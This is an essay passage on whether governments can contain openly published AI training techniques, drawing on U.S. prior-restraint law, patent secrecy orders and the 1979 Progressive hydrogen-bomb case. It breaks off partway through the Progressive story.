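# Can governments contain an algorithmic breakthrough once it has been openly published?

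## What it would mean to contain a published technique

Containing a published technique means limiting who learns it, how soon they learn it, or what they can do with it after its inventor has made it public. Governments have tried this with nuclear physics, encryption, virus research and designs for printable guns, sometimes days before publication and sometimes long after. They have used secrecy orders on patent applications, court injunctions, export licences, demands that a website remove a file, and private requests to the people involved. AI policy researchers now ask whether any of these tools would work on an algorithmic breakthrough, meaning a new way to build, train or run an AI model that gets more ability from the same computing power, or the same ability from less.

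They ask because a technique can be very small, while a dangerous system built with it may need a data centre. The transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models still use, rests on a formula that fits on one line. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation). Inspectors can find a building with 100,000 chips in it, so plans for restraining AI tend to start with the chips. Every published technique that reduces the computing power needed for training weakens such plans. Barnett collects estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 GPUs to train today, an equally able one would take 1,000 GPUs in a little over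 four years at the slower rate, or in about fourteen months at the faster rate. Barnett expects control through chips to fail if a single consumer GPU is ever enough.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would for this reason have states prohibit research that makes AI more efficient to train, and suggests that each state could start with publication and funding at home. That might help with work nobody has published yet. For work already published, Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists some 400 open research questions, including what anyone can do to limit the spread of algorithmic secrets once they are out. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI, so they have good reason to want an answer,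 but they do not offer one. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), which is much warier of heavy regulation, argues that outside a few very dangerous areas, controls on algorithmic ideas would probably not last long and their drawbacks would outweigh their benefits.

### The idea, the source code and the weights

When people say an AI breakthrough has "gotten out," they may mean the idea, the source code or the model weights, and a government's chances of containing it differ greatly among the three.

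The idea is the technique itself, as a person might explain it in words or formulas. Nobody can take it back, because a reader who hands over every copy of the paper can still write the method down again. Even ideas that companies don't publish have proved hard to keep secret. OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in written steps before it answers, with little explanation of how it was made, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek matched it within a few months with its R1 model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* treats this as evidence that outsiders can reconstruct an advance from very little information. It is good evidence that a skilled laboratory with its own chips can do so, but weaker evidence that others can.

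Source code, the human-readable text of a program, is an exact text, so a court can order a website to delete it and its author can enforce copyright in it. But copyright protects only the form of expression, not the ideas, as Justice William Brennan wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971). A programmer who has understood a deleted program can write another that does the same thing. Deleting the code therefore delays others by roughly the time a rewrite takes, which may be an afternoon for a short technique.

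Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Barnett puts the weights of the largest openly released models at about one terabyte, some three hundred million times the size of a page of text. No one can memorize that much, and anyone who loses the file has to train the model again at full cost. A government could therefore recall weights as long as the company has not released them and every copy is on machines the government can reach. After release, it no longer could. The file can be copied perfectly and run on a handful of GPUs, and Barnett doubts that a state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, even if it had.

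Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option of restraining AI and rates five of them "almost impossible" to reverse. Those five are continued algorithmic progress, new AI paradigms, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of one, and the release of autonomous models. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, but all five concern ideas or trained models, while the worst rating for hardware is "difficult".

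American law seems likely to make published algorithms even harder to contain relative to model weights. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect training algorithms as speech, because engineers write them for one another to read, but not weights, because nobody discusses a model's individual numbers. They are extrapolating from litigation over encryption software, and the law on AI is unsettled. If they are right, the government has a stronger legal basis for restricting weights, which it can at least guard before release, than for restricting a published idea, which it cannot take back.

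### Four strengths of containment

People who disagree about whether containment "works" may simply have different results in mind. There are four, from strongest to weakest:

1. Removing the idea from circulation. Three colleagues have read a typescript; all three return their copies and say nothing for the rest of their lives.
2. Keeping it from new readers. A journal withdraws an article and libraries lock up the issue, though the subscribers who read it still know what it said.
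3. Delaying its spread. A court holds up an article for six months, and a rival laboratory spends those months on a dead end.
4. Limiting its use. Anyone may read how a nuclear weapon works, but nobody will sell them enriched uranium.

Once a technique is in print, removing it is nearly impossible. A government can keep it from new readers for a while, but with less and less effect as the people who already know it talk, teach and change jobs. The value of that delay depends on how fast the field moves. Six months may matter a great deal to a country trying to build a bomb, but less in a field where a competitor needs only a few months to reproduce a result it has merely heard about. A government can also limit the use of a technique without restricting the idea itself. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to fissile material and algorithms to nuclear science, and on that comparison a state could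 let the science spread and still guard the material. The comparison holds only while the material stays scarce, and the falling computing requirements Barnett describes are a reason to doubt that it will.

### Four questions for any case

The historical cases involve very different technologies, and four questions make them comparable.

A published technique is harder to contain when the idea is short and complete, because a reader who can take in the whole method in one sitting can also pass it on. A design that also requires years of workshop experience spreads more slowly, whatever a court does.

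It matters where the copies were when the state acted. They might have been in one inventor's desk, in a printer's warehouse, or on mirrors, which are other people's servers, often abroad, that host copies.

An injunction binds only the people it names and those who act with them. Someone who got the same document from another source can keep sharing it until the government finds them too, and someone in another country may be able to keep sharing it even then.

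Containment ends when someone else publishes the idea, which can happen well before a judge lifts the order.

### The rule against prior restraint

A government that wants to stop a publication in the United States faces the law on prior restraint before any practical difficulty. A prior restraint is an order that forbids a communication in advance, rather than a penalty imposed afterwards. The distinction predates the United States. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone held that freedom of the press meant freedom from restraint before printing, and that a writer who printed something unlawful had to face the consequences.

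The U.S. Supreme Court's *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) made this a working rule of American constitutional law. A 1925 Minnesota law let a judge shut down any "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. In autumn 1927, a Minneapolis weekly, *The Saturday Press*, published nine issues alleging that a gangster controlled the city's gambling and that the police chief took part in graft. The county attorney sued, and the state courts permanently barred the publishers from producing any such newspaper. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four (Oregon State University, *Press Freedoms*). Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called the Minnesota procedure the essence of censorship, and officials who felt wronged could still sue for libel after publication.

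Hughes allowed exceptions, and most of the later argument has relied on one of them. He wrote that nobody would question a wartime government's power to prevent publication of "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". He made the remark in passing, since the case had nothing to do with war, but the example is well chosen. A sailing date is short and complete in itself, and an enemy submarine can act on it at once. The secret is worthless once the ship docks, so the order has to hold for only a week or two. A technique can be just as short and complete, but it stays useful for years, so an order against publishing it would have to last for years too.

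The exception faced a major test forty years later. In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing material from a classified history of American decision-making on Vietnam, soon known as the Pentagon Papers. After summaries had appeared three days in a row, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York issued a temporary restraining order in *United States v. New York Times Company* (1971). On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers. In a joint opinion of about a page, it held that there is "a heavy presumption" against any system of prior restraint, and that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying one here.

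The reasoning is in the separate opinions, of which lawyers quote Justice Potter Stewart's most. He could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". This was a stricter test than the "grave and irreparable" danger on which the government had asked the Court to act, because Stewart required harm that was nearly certain and that would follow directly and soon from publication. The standard was so high that he and Justice Byron White both voted to allow publication, even though Stewart believed the government was right about some of the documents and White was confident that publication would do substantial damage.

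Mark and Scher treat Stewart's sentence as the test for any secrecy scheme covering AI research. American lawyers commonly use it as the test too, but only White joined it. Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas would have allowed no restraint on the press. Brennan would have required proof, even for a temporary order, that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship already at sea. Justice Thurgood Marshall relied on Congress's refusal to give the President such a power. White also gave weight to the lack of a statute. That left room for a restraint authorized by statute, and in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin relied on the Atomic Energy Act to block an article on the hydrogen bomb.

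The answers to the four questions are discouraging for the government in the Pentagon Papers case, even though the papers were in one respect easier to contain than an AI technique would be. The study was a 47-volume history, and no page of it gave readers a method they could use. Douglas noted that numerous sets already existed, apparently under nobody's control, and that the President had sent one to Congress. The order against the *Times* did not bind the *Washington Post*, so the government had to sue again in another city. The restraint on the *Times* lasted about two weeks.

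Several justices saw that this mattered legally as well as practically. White wrote that with publication under way and many unauthorised people holding the documents, an injunction's power to prevent the harm was "doubtful at best". Justice John Harlan, who dissented, listed the extent of earlier dissemination among the questions the Court should have taken time to consider. Marshall cited an old maxim that a court of equity "will not do a useless thing". He was arguing that an injunction had to add something to the criminal law, but the maxim applies even better to a technique already stored on a thousand servers.

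White also reminded the newspapers that the government could still prosecute them after failing to get an injunction. He said he would readily uphold a conviction on facts too weak to justify a prior restraint. His position preserves Blackstone's distinction between restraining publication and punishing it afterward. But punishment helps contain information only through deterrence. It may discourage the next publisher, but it does nothing about people who have already read what the first one published.

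Classifying the research would not avoid these problems. The Pentagon Papers were classified long before the *Times* obtained them. Mark and Scher conclude from this that even if Congress let officials classify AI research, the government would still have to enforce the classification against a publisher who ignored it, and would then face the same presumption against prior restraint.

### Why the record is mostly American

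In a passage that Hughes quoted in *Near*, James Madison wrote that Britain protected the press from advance restraint by the executive, and that the American constitution protected it from the legislature as well. As a result, an American official who wants to silence a publisher usually has to persuade a judge, and the attempt leaves affidavits, dates and a reasoned opinion that anyone can read fifty years later. Officials elsewhere leave much less of a record when they can settle the matter with a telephone call.

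The cases are therefore a skewed sample. They offer little evidence about states that supervise their own researchers more closely. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* suggests that China's authorities, who are used to monitoring many organisations at once, might cope better than American or European ones with AI development spread across many small groups. The cases offer almost no evidence about what several governments could do together, because nearly every order in the record applied in only one country. They also over-represent failure, because an inventor who obeyed a secrecy order and never spoke of the work again would not appear in any law report. Mark and Scher point out that American security officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline, because a trial could expose more of the secret than the leak did.

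## Patent secrecy orders and the inventors who fought them in 1978

To get an American patent, an inventor has to describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled reader to make and use it. The Patent Office keeps the application confidential while it decides, so the government holds a complete account of an idea the public may not have seen. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) gives an example of why officials would want to intervene at that point. During the Second World War, the Navy had a copper paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months with almost no loss of speed. A Navy patent lawyer told Congress in 1950 that he could hand anyone a barrel of it and defy them to copy it in a reasonable time, but that a patent application for the paint was "a book which tells the complete story".

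Congress first let the Patent Office suppress applications in 1917, but only in wartime. It dropped the wartime condition in 1940, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made a series of temporary powers permanent. Under the Act, officials don't have to ask a judge before forbidding an inventor to disclose an idea.

### From application to order

Patent Office staff check every application against lists of sensitive technology that the defence agencies supply. The current lists are secret, but Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, describes one from 1971 that covered solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical warfare agents. When an application matches, the Office shows it to the agencies concerned. In fiscal 1979 the Office received 107,409 applications, referred 4,829 of them and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of these orders, 200 were on applications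 that had arrived with classification markings, mostly from the government's own laboratories and contractors, and the other 43 were on unmarked applications.

It is unclear how reliably the screening works today. In *Audit of USPTO's Handling of Patent Applications Containing Sensitive Information*, Ryan (2025) announced that the Commerce Department's inspector general would examine whether the Office has effective controls for identifying such applications.

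To obtain a secrecy order, an agency need only state its head's opinion that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security". The Patent Office must then issue the order, though it can first try to dissuade the agency by pointing out that the idea is already in print. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that the defence agencies had delegated the power to form this opinion to officials far below their heads.

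The USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest controls exports but otherwise lets the applicant use the technical data widely and apply for patents in certain countries. A stricter form requires people to treat the application like any other classified document. A general secrecy order covers cases that fit neither, including those from agencies outside the Defense Department.

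An order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely. During a national emergency, existing orders continue without renewal until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman declared an emergency in December 1950, during the Korean War, and its effect on secrecy orders lasted until March 1979. In 1980 three applications from the 1930s were still under orders issued in 1947. An order can also remain in force after the technology is declassified. The Air Force declassified a type of radar-absorbing tile in 1970, partly because the rest of the field had advanced, but the order on the patent application lasted until 1975.

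Anyone who wilfully discloses the invention risks a $10,000 fine, two years in prison and the loss of the patent. Inventors can claim compensation under the Act once the Patent Office finds the invention patentable. The committee called this right "more illusory than real". It counted 29 claims to the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders, and the department had turned down ten. Inventors have to prove what the invention would have earned, which is hard when they cannot tell any customers about it.

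The Act also aims to stop inventors from avoiding a secrecy order by applying for a patent abroad instead. An inventor needs a licence to file an American invention in another country first, and can lose the American patent by filing without one. Applying in the United States counts as a request for the licence, and if six months pass without a secrecy order, the applicant may file abroad. These rules cover patent filings, so the Act does not require a licence to send a paper to a foreign journal.

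### How many orders are in force

The Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit, publishes the Patent Office's annual figures on secrecy orders. A "John Doe" order is a secrecy order imposed on a private inventor whose work the government neither paid for nor owns.

| Fiscal year | In force at year's end | New | Rescinded | New John Doe orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 8 | 21 |
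| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 0 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 6 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 27 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 40 | 0 |

These numbers come from the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. For fiscal 2025, the patent attorney Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, gives 6,543 orders in force and 18 new John Doe orders. Those figures are plausible given the earlier ones, but the Federation's table does not confirm them because it ends with fiscal 2024.

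The 2024 total is higher than the 6,149 orders at the end of 1958, the peak of the Act's first three decades. The number of new orders nearly tripled in one year, mostly because the Navy and the Air Force asked for more. Still, a former commissioner of patents said in a lawsuit covered by IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) that only a few dozen of the Office's roughly 10,000 employees work on secrecy orders.

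Private inventors received 76 of the 674 new orders over the five years, or about one in nine. Most orders therefore go to people who work for the government or under contract to it. They often have to keep the work secret anyway and have little reason to complain. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, asked for only two new orders in those five years. It had a bad experience with the Act in 1978.

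### George Davida's cipher device

George Davida, who taught electrical engineering and computer science at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, had invented a device for encrypting computer data. The university's research foundation applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On 21 April 1978, the foundation, Davida and one of his graduate students received a secrecy order in the mail, issued at the NSA's request. According to *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), the order gave no reason, end date or indication of how to appeal.

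Davida later told Congress that he first heard of the order by telephone, while several students waiting to see him could not avoid overhearing. He was supposed to name everyone he had sent his technical report to, but the department secretary might have mailed it to anyone who asked. He had also put some of the material in a grant proposal to the National Science Foundation. He worried that if the idea surfaced somewhere, he would have to prove that he hadn't leaked it.

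Davida's chancellor wrote to the director of the National Science Foundation for help. Before the director could answer, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* printed the story and the *New York Times* picked it up. On 15 June, eight weeks after the order, he received a one-paragraph document cancelling it.

It isn't clear that the NSA had any right to request the order. The House Committee on Government Operations read the Act to mean that when a government agency has a property interest in an invention, only that agency may request secrecy. A National Science Foundation grant had supported Davida's work, but nobody had settled whether such a grant creates a property interest. The committee was sure that when a grant did create one, it was wrong to circulate the application among the defence agencies.

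Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, told the committee that the order had been a well-meaning attempt "to hold the line that had clearly already been passed by", and that a middle-level employee had been able to make the decision.

### Carl Nicolai's voice scrambler

Inman made the other decision himself. Carl Nicolai, William Raike and David Miller, in Seattle, had designed an inexpensive scrambler to keep outsiders from listening in on telephone and radio conversations. They applied for a patent on 20 October 1977 and received a secrecy order at about the same time as Davida did.

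The NSA's own specialists had advised against the secrecy order on Nicolai's scrambler, according to a passage from the agency's internal history that a reader of Schneier on Security (2021) posted. The scrambler used spread spectrum, which scatters a signal over a much wider range of frequencies than it needs. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, called the design a sophisticated use of well-known, openly available techniques. He argued that so many unclassified systems already used spread spectrum that it was "too late to try to close the door" with secrecy orders based on that alone. The history, *NSA Comes Out of the Closet*, dates from spring 1996, and the agency released it in April 2021, more than eleven years after someone requested it. *Security quote of the week* (2021) notes that its author's name is still secret.

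The research directorate and the directorate responsible for protecting American communications opposed the order. The operations directorate thought the scrambler was dangerous and supported the order. Inman chose, in his words, to "err on the side of national security".

Nicolai went to the press and accused the NSA of a general plan to limit Americans' privacy. He said it had bugged telephones for years and was now trying to stop a device that made this a little harder. The Patent Office lifted the order on 11 October 1978, nearly six months after issuing it, and the inventors got their patent in February 1980. Inman complained that the fight had been good for sales, since customers could conclude that anything the NSA wanted to restrict must be worth buying.

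Both inventors won through publicity, without going to court, but they had unusually good cases. Davida's report was in circulation before the order came, and Rosenblum had argued for Nicolai inside the NSA. An inventor whose idea was still secret might have protested just as publicly and failed. The two cases are good evidence that the NSA could not keep a secrecy order on ideas that were already partly public, but much weaker evidence about secrecy orders in general.

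### Why no court has ruled on the Act

By 1980 the Act had been in force for almost thirty years, and the House Committee on Government Operations found no order that a court had reviewed for appropriateness and no test of the Act against the First Amendment. The government had never prosecuted anyone for breaking an order. H. Miles Foy, a Justice Department lawyer, declined to tell the committee whether the Act was constitutional, partly because he had no judicial guidance. Three applicants had appealed to the Secretary of Commerce since 1958, and each time the Patent Office cancelled the order before the Secretary decided.

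The committee wanted Congress to explain why peacetime secrecy was necessary, to replace the "detrimental" test with a more demonstrable standard of harm, and to consider letting the Patent Office refuse a secrecy request. The Patent Office's 2025 notice still describes the "detrimental" test.

The constitutional claim finally came to court in 2014, when Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic sued the Air Force over a secrecy order on their method of protecting aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. Because the government had lifted the order by then, a federal court in Michigan treated the restriction on their speech as a past injury and said it had no jurisdiction to decide whether the order had been constitutional. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*, the couple settled for $63,000 in December 2015.

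Nestor searched two legal databases and found only one other relevant suit that raised the First Amendment, brought by a man who could never identify an order against him. Another may exist under seal. An inventor who sues while the order is in force risks losing because the evidence is secret, and one who waits until it ends no longer has a dispute for the court to resolve. So no court is known to have decided whether the Act violates the First Amendment, and the government can usually avoid a decision by rescinding the order.

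If a judge ever reaches the question, the government will have a statute to rely on, which it lacked in the Pentagon Papers case. But the *Times* was printing the government's own papers, while a John Doe order silences people about their own ideas on the basis of an official's opinion. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) considered these orders especially vulnerable for that reason. Nestor thinks the Act as a whole may well survive but that a private inventor could have a strong case against a particular order, which seems about right.

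### Whom an order cannot reach

Inman said that if Davida had published in an academic journal instead of seeking a patent, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order". Davida replied that patent income pays for university research. But Inman was right that the Act applies only when someone files a patent application. It therefore doesn't cover a scientist who publishes without seeking a patent, or an AI researcher who does the same by posting a new training method online. Foy told the committee that without a statute or an extraordinary danger, the government "may have no remedy at all" against a stranger.

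American law lets an inventor publish first and apply for a patent up to a year later. Nestor argues that the America Invents Act, which took effect in this area in 2013, weakened secrecy orders by widening the exceptions for disclosure before filing. For printed ideas the change looks small, since the earlier law already gave inventors a year after publication at home or abroad. Many inventors keep quiet because other countries are stricter and an early paper can lose them their foreign patents, so the system works best on people with commercial plans and good lawyers.

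A secrecy order works badly on people who already know the idea. Davida's order formally barred everyone who knew about his device from discussing it, but someone had to find those people first, and Davida couldn't say who had his report. Readers abroad would have been even harder to find.

The military had met the same problem with radar. In July 1943 the American government decided to suppress all public information about it, and the Army's reviewers were told to "refuse to recognize the principle of prior publication". A German patent had described the basic concept in 1904. Two months before the decision, Hermann Göring had read a report on a captured British radar set that German engineers had reassembled, and Japanese bombers were already using strips of metal screening to confuse American radar.

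Secrecy was more likely to work for a coating that kept objects from reflecting radar, which the physicist Otto Halpern developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology during World War II. In October 1945, an official reviewing the patent application recommended keeping it secret because Germany had tried to make such a material and fallen well short. The order lasted until 1959. Nobody had published the invention, and the patent order was only one of several things keeping it secret, since Halpern had worked under a government contract and strict security from the beginning.

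## The hydrogen bomb article that a judge blocked in 1979

Unlike the Invention Secrecy Act, the Atomic Energy Act applies to anyone who discloses certain facts about nuclear weapons, even someone who has never filed a patent application, worked for the government or seen a classified document. In 1979 the government used it to stop a small political magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The case is closer to suppressing an AI technique than the Pentagon Papers case was, because the article explained how something worked and its author said he had pieced the explanation together without access to secrets.

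### Secret from birth

In December 1945 Senator Brien McMahon introduced an atomic energy bill that would have let basic science circulate freely. Early the next year, news broke of Soviet spying on American and Canadian atomic projects, and McMahon's committee rewrote the bill. The section "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information", as the House Committee on Government Operations recounts. The senators gave up trying to separate basic science from technical know-how and created a single category called Restricted Data. Since 1954 it has covered all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy.

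Information ordinarily becomes classified when an official decides it should be secret, but anything that meets the definition of Restricted Data is secret as soon as it exists. Under *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, it stays secret until the government determines that it can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". Lawyers therefore call it "born secret" or "born classified". The press lawyer Goodale (1979), in *'Born Classified'*, pointed out that on this theory the government did not have to show that anyone had classified the information or leaked it.

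It was never clear that Congress meant the Act to cover private citizens' own ideas. The Attorney General advised in 1947 that it probably did, but suggested an amendment to remove any doubt, which Congress never passed. In the 1960s several companies became interested in gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the nuclear programme, drafted a rule on privately generated data. Justice Department lawyers doubted at first that the Act authorised such a rule, and the Commission never issued it. It went back to contracts under which companies accepted secrecy but received no money. Such contracts can work with a company that needs the government's cooperation, but were unlikely to work with a magazine that wanted to expose nuclear secrecy.

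### A manuscript sent in for checking

Howard Morland was a freelance journalist with little training in physics. According to Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, he interviewed weapons scientists and read encyclopedia articles, including one by Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. The historian Wellerstein writes in *From classified to commonplace* that Morland spent two years on the research and hoped to rally opposition to nuclear weapons by revealing their last well-kept secret. He wrote for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000.

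The Department of Energy learned what was in the article because the magazine sent it a copy. On 27 February 1979 the managing editor, Samuel Day, asked the department to check the article for technical accuracy. The Act did not require him to do so. Department officials later told Congress that the law does not forbid private citizens to possess Restricted Data, and the House Committee on Government Operations concluded that nobody could make them submit it for clearance either. If Day had sent the article straight to the printer, the government would probably have found out too late to stop publication.

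On 1 March the department's general counsel called to say that the article contained Restricted Data. The next day officials offered to help rewrite the secret passages so that the magazine could publish the rest. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that the magazine would print the whole article unless a court stopped it, and the government sued the following day.

Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary restraining order on 9 March. Both sides wanted more time to file evidence, so he held the main hearing on 26 March, which was also the deadline for the magazine's May issue. That day he made a last attempt at a settlement by proposing that a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a lawyer or retired judge take ten days to negotiate the deletions. The editors refused because they considered press freedom non-negotiable, according to the newspaper report *Judge,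 in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. Warren then issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until the court decides the case in full.

### Why Warren stopped the article

In his March opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, Warren began with the heavy presumption against prior restraint, then explained why the Pentagon Papers decision did not settle the matter. The Pentagon Papers were historical, while Morland described a technology in current use, and this time the government also had a statute. The Atomic Energy Act makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage, and it lets the government ask a court to prevent the crime. The magazine objected that the Act forbids people to "communicate, transmit or disclose" such data but doesn't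 mention publishing. Warren thought the three verbs plainly covered publication in a magazine.

Judge Warren added, less convincingly, that the government had shown little more than possible embarrassment in the Pentagon Papers case. Justice White had expected publication to do real damage and still voted for the newspapers, so Warren's summary made the decision look easier to set aside than it was.

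The judge based his decision mainly on a "disparity of risk". If he wrongly ruled against the magazine, he would seriously infringe its First Amendment rights, and as far as he knew he would be the first American judge to restrain a publication in this way. If he wrongly ruled against the government, he might help bring about a thermonuclear war, which would make press freedom meaningless for the people it killed. Unlike a bad law, which can be repealed later, a mistake that costs millions of lives is irreversible.

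This argument is flawed because it weighs a certain loss against a possible catastrophe regardless of how likely the catastrophe is. Warren wrote that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, yet he held that the government had met Justice Stewart's test of sure and immediate damage. If a country spends years building a weapon after reading an article, the harm is not immediate in any ordinary sense. By Warren's reasoning, a judge could block almost any publication if someone could describe a terrible enough outcome.

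Warren conceded that no reader could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large, sophisticated industry and resourceful scientists. He thought the danger was that a country that already had these might save time by avoiding "blind alleys". The defence argued that other countries would get the bomb sooner or later. Warren replied that time itself can matter a great deal, citing Hitler's V-1 and V-2, which came into service too late to change the course of the war. He also noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb about twenty-six years after the first American test. Seemingly basic ideas can be easy to miss. In the late 1930s, French physicists working on chain reactions overlooked an elementary point, and no other physicist noticed for about a year.

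However, the need for a large industry also means that only governments could have used the article, and a government with that much industry employs physicists. Wellerstein argues that if an outsider with little scientific background could work out the secret, it cannot have been much of an obstacle to a state with a nuclear programme.

The defence likewise argued in court that everything in the article was available to any "diligent seeker". It cited *United States v. Heine*, a 1945 appeals court decision about a man who had reported to Germany on the American aircraft industry. Heine had worked from magazines, trade catalogues, conversations and exhibits at the New York World's Fair, and the court stressed that these sources were all lawfully open to anyone willing to sift them. The government cited a more recent ruling that information does not become public merely because an expert can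 piece it together. It also had an affidavit from Hans Bethe, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, who believed that the article's design concepts appeared nowhere in the public literature.

Warren sided with Bethe. He found ideas in the article that he could not find in print, and he thought that recognising the relevant pieces and fitting them together took skill even when the pieces were public. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Taylor's case shows that a brilliant specialist can extract a secret from public material that means nothing to most people. It fits Morland rather badly, since he was not a specialist of any kind.

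### "The secret is out"

By June the defendants had much better evidence. Joe Manning, a reporter at the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, had written about the hydrogen bomb on 30 April and 1 May, using material he said he had found on library shelves. *Fusion* magazine had also run articles on the subject. Two of the government's own reports on thermonuclear weapons had been on the public shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. On 11 June both sides agreed in writing that one of these reports revealed all three ideas that the government called the essential secret of the bomb.

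The defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction because it no longer protected anything. He heard them behind closed doors on 12 June and refused on 15 June. His ruling was itself classified, and the defendants could not get permission to read it, according to Parker (2023), in *United States v. Progressive Inc.*

Warren considered the library reports first. In the June opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, he relied on *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975), a case about a book by a former CIA officer and a former State Department official. The appeals court in that case had held that classified information enters the public domain only when the government officially discloses it. It reasoned that readers discount the rumours that often appear in print but believe an official in a position to know. Warren decided that a clerical mistake was not an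 official disclosure and did not bind the government. The library had removed the reports as soon as the mistake came to light, but he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had already read them.

This part of the opinion is hard to defend. In *Knopf* the court worried about information that carries official authority, and few documents carry more than a weapons report in a weapons laboratory's own library. A physicist who found it there would have had no reason to doubt it because someone had filled in a form incorrectly. Warren also seems to have put the burden of proof on the wrong side. The government had to justify the restraint, yet when he could not tell from the evidence whether the secret had escaped, he held that nobody had shown the injunction to be useless. He said the reports were not in the public domain "from a legal point of view", but their legal status could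 not change what any reader had already learned from them.

He then turned to the newspaper and magazine articles, which were undeniably public, but found them speculative and vague. Some touched on one or another of the three ideas, but none set out all three accurately and in detail, as Morland's article had. Warren saw a large difference between stating the key concepts precisely and "merely mentioning numerous concepts that may or may not be important".

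He had a point here, because a weapons designer who reads a dozen hints, most of them wrong, still has to find out which ones are right, and testing each might take years. One accurate account removes that work. Similarly, in most technical fields, a reader with twenty plausible suggestions may be little better off than a reader with none.

But the point depends on readers being unable to tell an accurate account from an inaccurate one, and the government had already publicly confirmed that Morland's was accurate. To win the injunction, it had filed public affidavits in which Defense Secretary Harold Brown affirmed that the article's description of the bomb's basic principles was generally correct, and Jack Rosengren, a weapons consultant, swore that the article went far beyond anything else in print. Department rules forbade weapons experts to confirm or deny the accuracy of such articles.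 By the logic of *Knopf*, Morland was an outsider whose claims deserved no special belief until the government vouched for them in court.

On 25 April four staff members at the Argonne National Laboratory asked Senator John Glenn to have Congress investigate the release of classified information in the case. The department classified their letter. By Parker's count, seven newspapers printed it, but it remained officially secret until March 1980. When a reporter asked why, an official said the department was no longer trying to control its circulation.

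#### When a complete account is in print

Warren's distinction between scattered hints and a complete account helped the government only while no complete account was in general circulation. Once someone publishes one, the defence can use the same distinction, and the government would have to rely on the argument from *Knopf* that an unofficial publication, however accurate, is not a disclosure.

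Today's rules still reflect that argument. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Management of Restricted Data (RD), Formerly Restricted Data (FRD)*, an unauthorised release does not automatically declassify anything, though the department will consider declassification if the release is authoritative or credible enough. A fact can therefore remain legally secret after a magazine has published it. That status may still matter to government employees, who must not confirm the fact, and perhaps to a prosecutor, but it does not stop anyone else from reading it. In *Knopf*, the court conceded that some information might be so widely circulated and believed that official confirmation would add nothing, but it was reluctant to let judges decide when that had happened.

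Floyd Abrams, a press lawyer, told Congress in 1980 that he preferred a test based on how much the public actually knows, whatever the source. He thought that nobody could make published material secret again. Judges would find his test harder to apply than a search for an official declassification, but it measures what matters for containment.

Neither of Warren's arguments would work well against a typical AI research paper. Such a paper is meant to explain its technique completely, so the government could not call the technique scattered or speculative. Readers also would not need an official to confirm that it worked, since anyone with enough computing power could test it. Hydrogen bombs are unusual in that almost nobody who reads about a design can test it.

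### The newspaper that had no order against it

The magazine appealed and asked the U.S. Supreme Court to order a faster hearing. The Court refused on 2 July, on the ground that the magazine had forfeited any right to one through its own delays. By this time amateurs were trying to work out how the bomb was designed, some of them determined to prove that the design was not secret. One was Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California. On 27 August he sent a letter on thermonuclear weapon design to three members of Congress and several newspapers. It contained substantially the same Restricted Data as Morland's article.

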